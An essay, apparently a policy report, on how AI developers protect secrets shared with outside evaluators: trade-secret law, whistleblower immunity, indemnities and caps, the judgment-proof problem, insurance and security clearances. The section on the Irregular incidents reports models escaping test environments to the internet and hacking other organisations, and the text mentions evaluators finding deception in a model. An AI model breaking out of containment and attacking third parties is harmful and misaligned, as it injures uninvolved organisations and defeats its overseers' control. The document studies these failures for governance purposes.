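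AI developers release improved models so often that a rival's sudden advance is much weaker evidence of trade-secret theft. If an evaluator told a rival which training method had failed, there would be even less evidence, because the rival would just skip an experiment.

### Changing employers in California

In many states a former employer can argue that someone who takes a similar job at a competitor will inevitably use what she knows, even if she took no files. Courts that accept this "inevitable disclosure" argument can restrict her new job before she has done anything wrong. California rejects it. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), an appeals court there reasoned that accepting the argument would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete (a promise not to work for a competitor), and California voids almost all non-competes.

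The DTSA similarly prevents a federal judge from barring someone from a job merely because of what that person knows, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation. The order against Li met this standard because xAI had presented evidence that he held its files. The order also ended once the files were gone, whereas a non-compete would have lasted for a fixed time regardless of what he had kept.

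A developer in California therefore can't easily use trade-secret law to keep an evaluator who remembers what she learned away from its rivals. It may try contracts instead, through the bars on simultaneous work and the cooling-off periods that developers and evaluators discussed in autumn 2026. An evaluation organisation can promise not to send the same person to two developers within three months, and California courts are more tolerant of restrictions between businesses than of restrictions on where a person can work. But an evaluator's own promise not to work for a competitor after leaving would probably be unenforceable, so she could leave and join a rival without the organisation breaking its promise.

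### Proving a case against an outsider

The DTSA and the criminal statute apply to outsiders and employees alike, but the evidence is likely to differ. An employee normally uses a company laptop and a personal login, so the developer can show which files she opened and when. An outside evaluator may work on her own organisation's computers and share a key with colleagues, in which case the developer could tell from its logs that someone at the organisation had run a query, but not who. An embedded evaluator who uses company hardware leaves much the same evidence as an employee.

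An outside evaluator's duty of confidence can also be less direct than that of a developer's employee, who signs an agreement with the developer and, at companies like xAI, a second document when she leaves. If the evaluator's organisation signed the NDA, the developer may have to show that the evaluator knew about it. Training records and confidentiality labels would help show this, so the measures METR uses to prevent mistakes could also become evidence against a METR employee who leaked on purpose.

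Intent is often easier to prove against an employee than against an outside evaluator. Ding took files while he was discussing a job with a start-up that could use them. An evaluator usually has no such offer, and publishing findings is part of her job. She may honestly believe that the developer approved a passage or that she learned a fact elsewhere. If she has worked for three developers, she may not remember which one told her the fact. Doubts about her intent could defeat a criminal charge, but they help her less in a civil case, where the developer only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true.

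Ding and Li were both employees, so neither case settled how a court would treat an outside safety researcher who discloses a secret as a warning.

### Reporting a secret in confidence

In section 1833(b), the DTSA gives any individual, including an outside evaluator, immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law for two kinds of disclosure. She may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing under seal.

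Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example, who found deception in an unreleased model, learns that the developer told a state regulator its tests had found none. If she suspects that this false statement broke the law, she may give the transcripts to a lawyer or, in confidence, to the state's attorney general, even if she turns out to be wrong about the violation.

The immunity may not help a researcher if the developer has made no false statement and no law forbids what it is doing. This is a serious gap in a field with few binding rules, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. The immunity also mentions only American officials, so it might not cover a report to the European Commission or the UK's AI Security Institute.

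Section 1833(b) would not protect an evaluator who published the transcripts, however serious the danger, because publication is not a disclosure in confidence. It also would not protect one who sent them to a private safety group. Congress chose a compromise that lets authorities investigate a company without its competitors learning its secrets. This works well if the authorities act, but if they don't, the section protects no further step by the evaluator.

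The immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law, so a developer might still sue for breach of contract, although a court may refuse to enforce an NDA against a report of a crime. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence or stop the developer from cancelling the evaluator's access.

An employer has to mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements with employees, who for this purpose include individual contractors and consultants. If the employer leaves the notice out, it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee. In the earlier example, this would cut the maximum award from $4.5 million to $1.5 million.

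### Who counts as a whistleblower

Section 1833(b) can protect a person from a trade-secret lawsuit, while whistleblower laws aim to protect her from retaliation such as dismissal. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company in a California court. He claims that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns about Grok to its leaders. Outside researchers can lose their access for similar reasons, but most whistleblower laws were written for employees.

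California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The developer may not retaliate against them for such reports or use a contract to prevent them from reporting. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer in another department who notices the danger.

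The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further, covering self-employed people and anyone working under the direction of a contractor or supplier. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act.

| Law | Developer's employees | Individual contractors | Staff of an outside evaluator |
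|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only those with safety-risk duties | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator is a contractor or supplier |

The last column matters most for organisations such as METR, because a law that protects only a developer's own employees and contractors may not cover these organisations' staff. The EU directive avoids this problem. It also protects organisations connected to the person who reports, and it treats early cancellation of a contract as a possible form of retaliation.

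The directive can also protect publication. A person may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. If she meets the conditions, she may lawfully reveal a trade secret when doing so is necessary to expose the breach. However, the breach must be one of EU law that the directive covers. An American court hearing a claim under an American NDA would not have to apply the directive.

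### A safe harbour for research

Researchers who test public models without an agreement face a different legal risk. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, they have to ask it to, which may violate the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), proposes that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research, as long as they follow established rules for reporting flaws.

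Software companies often make the first promise to people who look for security holes. The second, to leave researchers' accounts open, is harder for an AI developer to keep because a researcher and a criminal may send the same requests. If developers had to leave an account open whenever its owner claimed to be doing research, criminals would claim that too. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could vet researchers, and that developers could offer a fair appeals process. This would reduce the problem, but it would exclude some independent researchers.

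Developers also have reasons to limit what researchers may do with their findings. Publishing a reliable way around a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed the flaw may help attackers more than the public. A developer may also want to exclude distillation, since someone copying a model could call the work an evaluation. Both limits are reasonable if the developer defines them narrowly. Researchers could not rely much on a rule that let the developer decide afterward which research was in good faith.

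The proposed safe harbour would help an academic who studies a released model far more than it would help an embedded evaluator. The academic mainly needs to know that the developer won't sue her or close her account. An evaluator who has signed an NDA would remain bound by it, because a promise not to punish testing doesn't permit publishing what the developer disclosed in confidence.

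## When a university or nonprofit answers for a breach

Few researchers could pay for the damage if they leaked a developer's training method. The developer therefore has good reason to want a university, company or nonprofit to be liable for a breach as well, since an institution usually has more money and can supervise the researcher's work.

### Who signs, and for whom

A professor usually has no authority to sign a contract for her university. The university's research agreements office signs it, and she may also sign to confirm that she has read the terms. If she signs alone, the developer may have a claim only against her, as it would with an independent researcher who has no institution to sign for her.

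An institution's signature does not by itself bind the students and staff who will see the secrets. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* handle this problem in a way that an evaluation contract could copy. The terms, in a version for US government bodies that buy through a reseller, were written for ordinary customers, not for safety research. A customer may share Anthropic's confidential information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it and have agreed to confidentiality duties at least as strict as the customer's own. The customer is then "responsible for all acts and omissions" of those people. Anthropic accepts the same responsibility for its own staff when it receives a customer's secrets.

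If a university signed a clause like this and a student in the professor's lab posted a transcript from a non-public model, the developer could claim against the university without showing that it was at fault. Without the clause, a court would probably ask whether the student was an employee and whether she had acted within the scope of her job. A researcher who sells documents to a rival would normally be acting outside that scope, so the clause covers deliberate theft better than the general law on employers' liability.

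OpenAI's supplier agreement requires the institution, as supplier, to implement and enforce procedures that minimise unauthorised disclosure, according to the excerpts OpenAI published. METR's training and confidentiality labels are procedures of this kind. A written policy that nobody enforced would not be enough. The excerpts include no indemnity, liability cap, insurance requirement or audit right, though the full contracts may.

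### Indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Under Anthropic's customer terms, the customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims about the customer's data or prohibited use of the service, and must pay any resulting judgment. This indemnity does not cover sales Anthropic loses after a leak. To recover those losses, Anthropic would have to claim breach of confidentiality.

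That claim would be worth little under the same terms. Apart from indemnities and a few exceptions such as fraud, neither side can owe more than the fees paid for the customer's use over the previous 12 months, and neither can recover lost profits. If a customer had paid $50,000 for that period and then carelessly leaked a secret worth $10 million, Anthropic could recover at most $50,000.

Outside evaluators often pay nothing for access, so the same formula would set their cap at zero. An evaluation contract needs another figure, such as a fixed sum or the amount of the evaluator's insurance. It could also apply the cap to accidental leaks but not deliberate ones, so that one misdirected email would not ruin a nonprofit.

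### If the leaker is an employee

A developer controls its own employees' work, laptops and pay. But an employer normally answers for its employees' leaks, so if one of the developer's own employees leaks, the developer has no separate employer to hold responsible.

Suppose an engineer with $2 million in savings reveals a method that is worth $1 billion to her employer. Even if a court took everything she had, the company would bear 99.8% of the loss. It might recover more from a rival that used the method, but it would have to prove that use, which xAI failed to do against OpenAI.

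If an outside researcher's university or nonprofit answers for her breach, the developer can bring a claim against the institution as well as against her, but it has to rely on the institution to supervise her.

### Obstacles at public universities

Courts usually treat a public university in the United States as part of the state that runs it, so under the Eleventh Amendment a private company generally cannot sue one for damages in federal court unless the state consents. Congress tried to remove this immunity for patent infringement, but the Supreme Court held in *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999) that Congress had exceeded its powers. Congress did not try to remove it in the DTSA, and section 1833(a) of that act creates no right to sue over "otherwise lawful activity" by a state's governmental bodies.

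The developer may still be able to sue in state court, because many states allow contract claims against themselves, often with special procedures or limits on damages. A federal court can also order state officials to stop a continuing violation of federal law. The state's immunity generally does not cover a professor whom the developer sues personally, though state law may give her some protection. The threat of damages may therefore fall mainly on the professor, who is least able to pay.

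A university may also be legally unable to indemnify a developer. The Texas constitution restricts the creation of state debt, and the state's attorney general has treated an open-ended promise to indemnify as a forbidden debt. A Texas university may offer to indemnify a developer "to the extent permitted by law", but the law may not permit any indemnity. Anthropic has already accepted a similar limit for government customers, whose indemnities are enforceable under its terms only as far as the law permits. The terms waive the indemnity for federal agencies subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act, which stops agencies from committing money that Congress has not appropriated.

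Public universities also have to answer requests for their records. Under the Texas Public Information Act, a university cannot make a document confidential just by promising a company to keep it secret. The Act exempts trade secrets, and the company can argue to the attorney general that the exemption applies, but an email about an embarrassing test result may contain no trade secret. Anthropic's government terms require customers to notify Anthropic before releasing anything under the federal equivalent, the Freedom of Information Act, so that Anthropic can seek an exemption. A developer could reduce the problem by letting the professor read sensitive documents on the developer's systems, which would leave fewer copies in the university's files.

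Publication restrictions can create export control problems at both private and public universities. US rules treat the release of certain technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. If a professor lets a developer veto her paper, her results may lose this exclusion. If the technology is controlled, the university might then need a licence before some of her foreign students could work on the project.

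Many universities therefore refuse such a veto. The University of California, for example, generally does not let sponsors decide what its researchers may publish. Universities commonly accept a short review in which the sponsor removes its own confidential information. OpenAI's supplier agreement, which requires written approval and sets no deadline, would be hard to reconcile with these policies. Narrow redactions like those in Anthropic's agreement with METR would be easier to accept. However, the exclusion covers research results but not the secrets a developer supplies for the research, so a professor who receives controlled technology may need a licence to share it with her students even if she can publish freely.

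A professor could avoid some of these obstacles by taking leave and signing as an individual contractor, as Greenblatt did at Anthropic. She would not have sovereign immunity, but the developer also could not collect from her university if she breached the contract.

### Why a larger claim may not buy more care

An institution that accepts full responsibility for a leak can still pay only what it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that liability beyond a person's assets gives him no further reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 just like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases.

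Suppose a leak costs a developer $1 billion, and the institution responsible can pay $71 million, the sum METR reported in funding commitments in August 2026. The developer could recover at most 7.1% of its loss. If METR were the defendant, the developer would probably recover less, because commitments are not the same as cash, donors may have restricted how METR can use the money, and METR would spend some of it on legal fees.

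In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) that it will cause a loss *L*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But a party that is indifferent to risk, has assets *y* smaller than *L*, and must pay for every accident it causes will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It therefore tends to take too little care, and the less it owns, the less care it takes.

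For example, suppose an evaluator can spend $500,000 a year on better security and reduce the annual chance of a $1 billion leak from 1% to 0.5%. This lowers the expected loss by $5 million, so the evaluator ought to spend the money. But with $71 million at stake, its own expected loss falls by only $355,000, so it won't spend the $500,000 if it cares only about money.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which holds a party liable only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose proper care in the example includes the $500,000 of security. Without that security, the evaluator has an expected liability of $710,000 a year (1% of $71 million). With it, the evaluator owes nothing even if a leak occurs, so it will pay up to $710,000 for the security.

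A developer may therefore get more care from a small evaluator by agreeing to excuse it if it took specific precautions than by holding it responsible for every leak. The developer would give up its claim if a leak happened despite those precautions, but that claim was worth at most 7.1% of the loss.

### Insurance and minimum assets

Insurance could make more money available to pay for a breach. At a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss, a policy covering all of it would cost $10 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. An evaluator with $71 million would spend about a seventh of that each year, and 92.9% of the premium would cover losses beyond what it could pay itself. Shavell showed that parties unable to pay for all the harm they might cause may rationally buy no insurance.

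The developer could require insurance and pay for it, but it would then mostly be insuring itself. If it refused to pay, the evaluator would have to find the money elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that who pays evaluators, and how, is still unsolved.

Insurance may also weaken the evaluator's reasons to take care. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, but weakens them if it cannot. An insurer could check whether an evaluator allows logins only from approved devices, and charge less if it does, but it could not easily check what a researcher says in social conversation. A policy might therefore improve protection against intruders while doing little about careless talk.

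Developers could instead refuse to work with any organisation below a certain size, but Shavell notes that such a rule can exclude parties that ought to take part. A requirement of $1 billion in assets would exclude METR and favour large consultancies such as Accenture, whose other business with Anthropic is the kind of conflict the AI Evaluator Forum objected to in its letter. It would also favour rich universities, but the public ones have the immunities described above, and the institutions that are easiest to sue often have the least money to pay damages.

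### What an evaluator loses besides money

An evaluator may worry more about losing the access its work depends on than about paying damages for a leak. METR, for example, has studied internal models from four companies. If it leaked one company's secrets, the other three would have reason to reconsider working with it.

The value an evaluator places on its reputation and future access can close much of the gap in Shavell's model. In the example above, spending $500,000 on security halves the risk from 1% to 0.5%, which is worthwhile if the evaluator has more than $100 million at stake. If METR valued its reputation and future access at more than $29 million on top of its $71 million, it would buy the security even under a rule that made it pay for every leak. That assumption does not seem demanding for an organisation whose whole purpose depends on access. METR also publicly described two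 attacks on its own systems, although it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information, which suggests it puts considerable value on being trusted.

The prospect of losing reputation and access is a weaker deterrent for an evaluator that is new or about to close, since it has less to lose. It also deters institutions more than the individuals inside them. METR's reputation gives it a reason to train and supervise its staff, but a researcher who plans to join a rival next month will not be there if developers stop working with METR. Developers also cannot withdraw access from the right organisation unless they know where the leak came from.

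### After the Irregular incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached the internet from test environments run by Irregular, an Israeli security-testing company, and had broken into other organisations' systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular attributed one of the Anthropic incidents to "human oversight".

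Irregular said it had no evidence that these incidents had leaked any customer's data, which is the usual worry about evaluators. They harmed third parties who had signed no agreement, so a confidentiality clause does not protect them. Those third parties might be able to sue Irregular, the developer or both, and an indemnity would then determine which of the two companies paid. According to The Record, neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly whether any of the affected organisations are considering legal action.

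Anthropic's customer terms make the customer cover claims that arise from prohibited uses. Similar terms would be a poor fit here because a developer that commissions a hacking test has asked for behaviour it would otherwise prohibit, sometimes from a model with its safeguards reduced. Dividing responsibility according to what each party controls would be fairer. The evaluator would be responsible for failing to isolate the test from the internet, and the developer would be responsible if its model broke out of an environment that both had approved. The liability waivers for good-faith research that Hurel and colleagues recommend could protect the evaluator in such a breakout without excusing a failure to isolate the test.

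Irregular has more resources than most evaluators. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Even if its owners could sell it at that price after a disaster, the proceeds would cover less than half of a $1 billion claim.

OpenAI responded on 4 August with a post about the Irregular incident and a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks", including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope and decides whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly evaluators report incidents. The post did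 not impose new requirements on evaluators. Anthropic has gone further, according to Captain Compliance.

The incident shows why the timing of notice matters. The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. It may have needed those six days to work out what had happened, but another evaluator could have been running the same model with similar settings in the meantime. A contract could require a brief warning within a day and a full account later, so that an evaluator could give notice quickly and still have time to establish the facts.

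OpenAI did not end its partnership with Irregular. It praised the company's cooperation and said it looked forward to continuing to work together. This is some evidence that an evaluator can honestly report a mistake without losing access. That matters because an evaluator that expected to lose its contract would have a reason to delay the report. But a developer might be less forgiving if the mistake had exposed its own secrets.

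Developers also need a way to investigate problems discovered after a test ends. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts usually cover a single engagement and neglect the evaluator's infrastructure. If an evaluator discovers a faulty configuration three months later, its client should be able to find out which tests used it. That search can be large, as when Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents. The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", similar to the records software companies keep of which version they deployed, how it was configured and who approved it.

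A right to audit the evaluator would let a developer check such records for itself. Irregular's public account gave outsiders little to check. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that it included no dates, no names of people responsible for the corrections and no criteria for judging them. But if OpenAI's auditors could search all of Irregular's logs, they might also read about Meta's unreleased models. The developer and evaluator could avoid this by storing each client's records separately or by hiring an independent auditor who reports only on the client's own tests.

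Irregular is writing a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI intends to take part. If other evaluators adopt the paper's recommendations, courts may start using them to decide whether an evaluator took reasonable care. Any later mistakes by Irregular would then be judged by a standard it helped write.

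## Security clearances and sworn access for outside experts

Contracts and liability rules let a developer recover money after a leak if the liable party can pay. Governments protect their own secrets more aggressively. They investigate people before granting them access, and they can imprison those who leak. Their main tool is the security clearance, a decision that a person may see classified information if her work requires it. Some people in the AI industry want clearances for the staff who build frontier models, and outside researchers could in principle hold them too.

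### From sponsor to prepublication review

An American researcher can't apply for a clearance herself. A federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, has to sponsor her for a job that requires it. Her employer usually needs its own clearance too, called a facility clearance. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a company cannot nominate itself for one and that its sponsor must tie the request to a specific contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most US background investigations, then examines the company's owners, parent companies and investors for foreign influence. An AI evaluator without classified government work would normally be unable to get a clearance.

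The researcher then fills in a long questionnaire about where she has lived and worked, her foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. The government has used the same three forms for over 30 years, but in April 2026 DCSA began introducing a simpler one internally, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026). Lying on the form is a federal crime, whereas if she lied on a developer's form she would normally lose only the work.

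Investigators check her answers. For a Secret clearance, they rely mostly on records. For Top Secret, the highest level, they also interview her and people who know her, who may include neighbours and former employers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA official reports waiting about six months and notes that CIA applicants also take a polygraph test.

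An official, the adjudicator, makes the decision under 13 guidelines, which the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) sets for the executive branch. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. The adjudicator considers the "whole person", so an old debt that the applicant has repaid counts for less than a recent one they hid. But a single serious concern can be enough to refuse an applicant.

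Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Applying this rule means knowingly turning away some trustworthy people, like the 25 honest researchers in the earlier background-check example. However, under the directive, an agency may not refuse someone solely because of how an examiner read her polygraph charts.

A contractor who is denied a clearance can usually learn the reasons and ask for a hearing, but is unlikely to overturn the decision in court. The directive creates no right to judicial review, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the decision to grant a clearance belongs to the executive branch.

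A researcher who gets a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government and receives a security briefing. She still may see only the classified information her work requires, a principle called need-to-know. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who designs submarines has no right to read classified files about satellites.

The government keeps checking a researcher after it clears her. Under continuous vetting, software searches criminal, financial and other records and alerts officials to new problems. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended the periodic reinvestigation of contractors, though they must still submit a new questionnaire every five years. The backlog of alerts that needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted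 Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

People with access to classified information also usually have to let the government review what they write about their work before they publish it, and this obligation often lasts for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book about the fall of Saigon that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without this review. The government did not claim in the case that the book revealed anything classified.

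### Eight months and $6,240

Contractors wait an average of more than six months for either of the main clearances, according to figures DCSA presented in 2026, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

| Average days for a contractor's first clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
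| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

Other official figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA cut its investigations for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret ones, from 157 days to 60, but this counts only the fastest 90% of cases and excludes the decision, which now takes longer than the investigation. ClearanceJobs points out that government-wide averages also include many military recruits, so they describe contractors poorly. The underlying data may be unreliable too. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on another recruitment site's blog, cites a Government Accountability Office finding that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

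DCSA hopes to speed up the process with AI that makes many small decisions and passes the results to a human. The agency claims that this is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That would speed up the investigation, but more than half of the wait comes after it, according to the averages above.

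The fees are small by comparison. From October 2026, the Defense Department pays $735 for a Secret-level investigation and decision and $6,240 for a Top Secret one, according to DCSA (2025). Continuous vetting adds $7.90 a month, and inquiries abroad can add $990. Top Secret clearances and a year of continuous vetting for a team of six embedded evaluators would cost about $38,000. The government normally pays for a contractor's investigation, but the contractor must pay for its own security staff and secure rooms.

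### What a developer cannot copy

A developer can imitate much of this system. It can divide its secrets into compartments, as METR does with its codenames and restricted folders. It can brief researchers when they arrive and leave, repeat its checks every year, and review their papers. But it can't search the government's files. DCSA's price list includes a check of the FBI's investigation files for $24 and one with the Treasury's financial-crimes unit for $10, neither of which a private company can buy.

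An adjudicator may use counterintelligence information, including classified reports, which might show that a researcher's former supervisor works for a foreign service. This information matters most when a foreign state has sent the researcher and given her a clean history.

A developer also cannot classify its own secrets. Executive Order 13526 governs classification and applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It forbids officials to classify anything in order to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. The government usually does not own, produce or control a developer's training method, and even if it did, officials could not classify the method to keep it from a rival.

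Clearing a researcher therefore does not make the developer's secrets government secrets. If a researcher with a Top Secret clearance sold a training method to a competitor, prosecutors would have to use trade-secret law, as they would against anyone else. She might also lose her clearance, because the guideline on protected information covers proprietary information too. That risk would frighten someone whose career depends on classified work but would mean little to an academic who obtained a clearance for one project.

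It is easier to convict someone of disclosing defence secrets than of stealing trade secrets. Under the Espionage Act, disclosing national defence information without authority carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant meant anyone to profit. A wish to warn the public might help a researcher charged with trade-secret theft, but it would probably not help her under the Espionage Act. The Act also punishes losing such information through gross negligence.

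Congress could change what counts as secret, as it has already done for nuclear weapons. Federal regulations define "Restricted Data" as "all data concerning design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless the government has declassified it, with no exception for private work. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. If Congress applied the same idea to AI, an outside researcher who discovered something dangerous in her own laboratory might be barred from telling anyone about it.

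A milder nuclear rule covers some sensitive but unclassified information. The Energy Department's rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, require authorisation to see this information, and the department may add controls for people who are not US citizens. A similar rule for AI could protect a few technical details without classifying the work of whole laboratories.

### Outside AI researchers as clearance holders

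The citizenship requirement would exclude many AI researchers. Executive Order 12968 reserves clearances for US citizens. A foreign national can at most receive a Limited Access Authorization, which DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* distinguishes from a clearance. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project, and ends when the project does. The researcher must still undergo the more expensive investigation that Americans undergo for Top Secret, and the sponsor must get a disclosure decision or an export licence before applying.

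According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, these authorisations are for rare cases in which a foreigner has an unusual skill or urgently needed expertise, and the government must generally show that nobody with a clearance is available. A few specialists in AI deception might qualify, but a doctoral student with only a good idea for an experiment would not. Citizens with relatives abroad may also struggle to get a clearance, since adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could put pressure on the family.

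Getting a clearance can also take longer than the evaluation itself. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, while the average Top Secret clearance takes almost 35 weeks. Staff who applied on the day the pilot began would, on average, be cleared about six months after it ended. An evaluator could avoid this delay by keeping some staff permanently cleared, but it would first need a sponsor with continuing classified work for them.

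Governments shorten the wait by letting people start before vetting is finished. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% of workers can begin their jobs before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The risk is that the remaining vetting may never be completed. In January 2025, President Trump authorised interim access for new White House staff for up to six months. Homeland Security News Wire reported that one aide worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process.

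Academic publication would suffer as well. Some universities refuse classified research, and MIT does its classified work at a separate laboratory off its main campus. The rules might also expand after a professor had accepted a clearance. The Federation of American Scientists compared two versions of the review policy for staff of the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. The later version no longer let staff use their own judgement in informal conversations, and it extended review to unclassified material that might be "otherwise sensitive". An AI evaluator under such a policy would struggle to answer questions at a conference.

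The most serious problem is political, because if evaluators needed clearances, the government could decide who was allowed to examine a developer, including one whose models its own agencies used. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. Later that year the administration revoked the clearances of 37 current and former intelligence officials. Improve the News' *Trump Revokes Security Clearances of 37 Intelligence Officials* reports that supporters said the officials had misused intelligence for partisan ends, while critics called the revocations politicisation.

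The government's power to revoke clearances can affect an evaluator who keeps hers, if she knows that one sentence in a report might lead to her colleagues losing theirs. She already depends on the developer for her next invitation, and a clearance requirement would make her depend on the government too.

Clearances do much better on portability. According to the Performance Accountability Council, when a cleared worker moves to another organisation within the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), accepting her existing clearance takes about two days. Evaluators have no comparable arrangement, so a researcher who works with four developers may have to satisfy four sets of security staff. Developers could set one up without government involvement by agreeing on a single check and recognising the result. However, a refusal by one developer could then lead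 all four to refuse her, so she would need to see the reasons and be able to challenge them.

### The case for clearing people anyway

Some tests require secrets that only a government has. If a model describes a step in building a nuclear weapon, an evaluator without a clearance can't tell whether the description is correct, because the answer is classified. A weapons scientist with a clearance can, but she may not be allowed to explain her answer to the developer.

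Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, have worked together since 2024. The agency's specialists tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for conversations. So a small number of cleared people can do the work that requires classified knowledge and give everyone else a result they can use.

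Clearances also let a government share warnings. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service was trying to recruit an evaluator's staff, it might be able to warn only someone with a clearance. The United States already clears some people at banks and power companies for this purpose. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry and improve channels for sharing threat intelligence.

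Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become decisive for military power, and he expected foreign states to steal whatever developers failed to protect. He argued that people with access to the key secrets would eventually need intensive vetting, constant monitoring and clearances, and that the work would have to move into highly secure facilities. If he is right about the stakes, these measures are worth considering even if they mean losing some foreign researchers and some openness.

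Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for the few people who can copy the weights or who know a complete training method, a group that excludes most outside researchers. A system strict enough for that group would keep out almost everybody who now checks the developers' claims, and the public would know less about the models he considers dangerous. Such a system also would not stop every leak, since people with clearances have leaked before.

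Clearances therefore make sense in only a few cases. An evaluation organisation might have two or three cleared employees for tests that involve weapons or foreign intelligence, and rely on private checks and limited access for everyone else.

### Government institutes as vetted evaluators

Developers can already share a model with people whom a government has vetted, such as staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. According to its job advertisements, the institute requires a criminal record check and the British civil service's basic screening, and strongly prefers candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check. Some posts require further vetting. British clearances generally depend more on years of residence than on citizenship, so the institute can hire foreign researchers whom an American agency could not clear.

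The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the Commerce Department and can draw on specialists from defence, energy and intelligence agencies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

CAISI's staff also face a criminal penalty that no developer could impose by contract. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A convicted employee faces up to a year in prison and loses her job. Unlike ordinary trade-secret theft, this crime requires no intent to benefit anyone. The Act protects a developer's private secrets directly, which a clearance does not.

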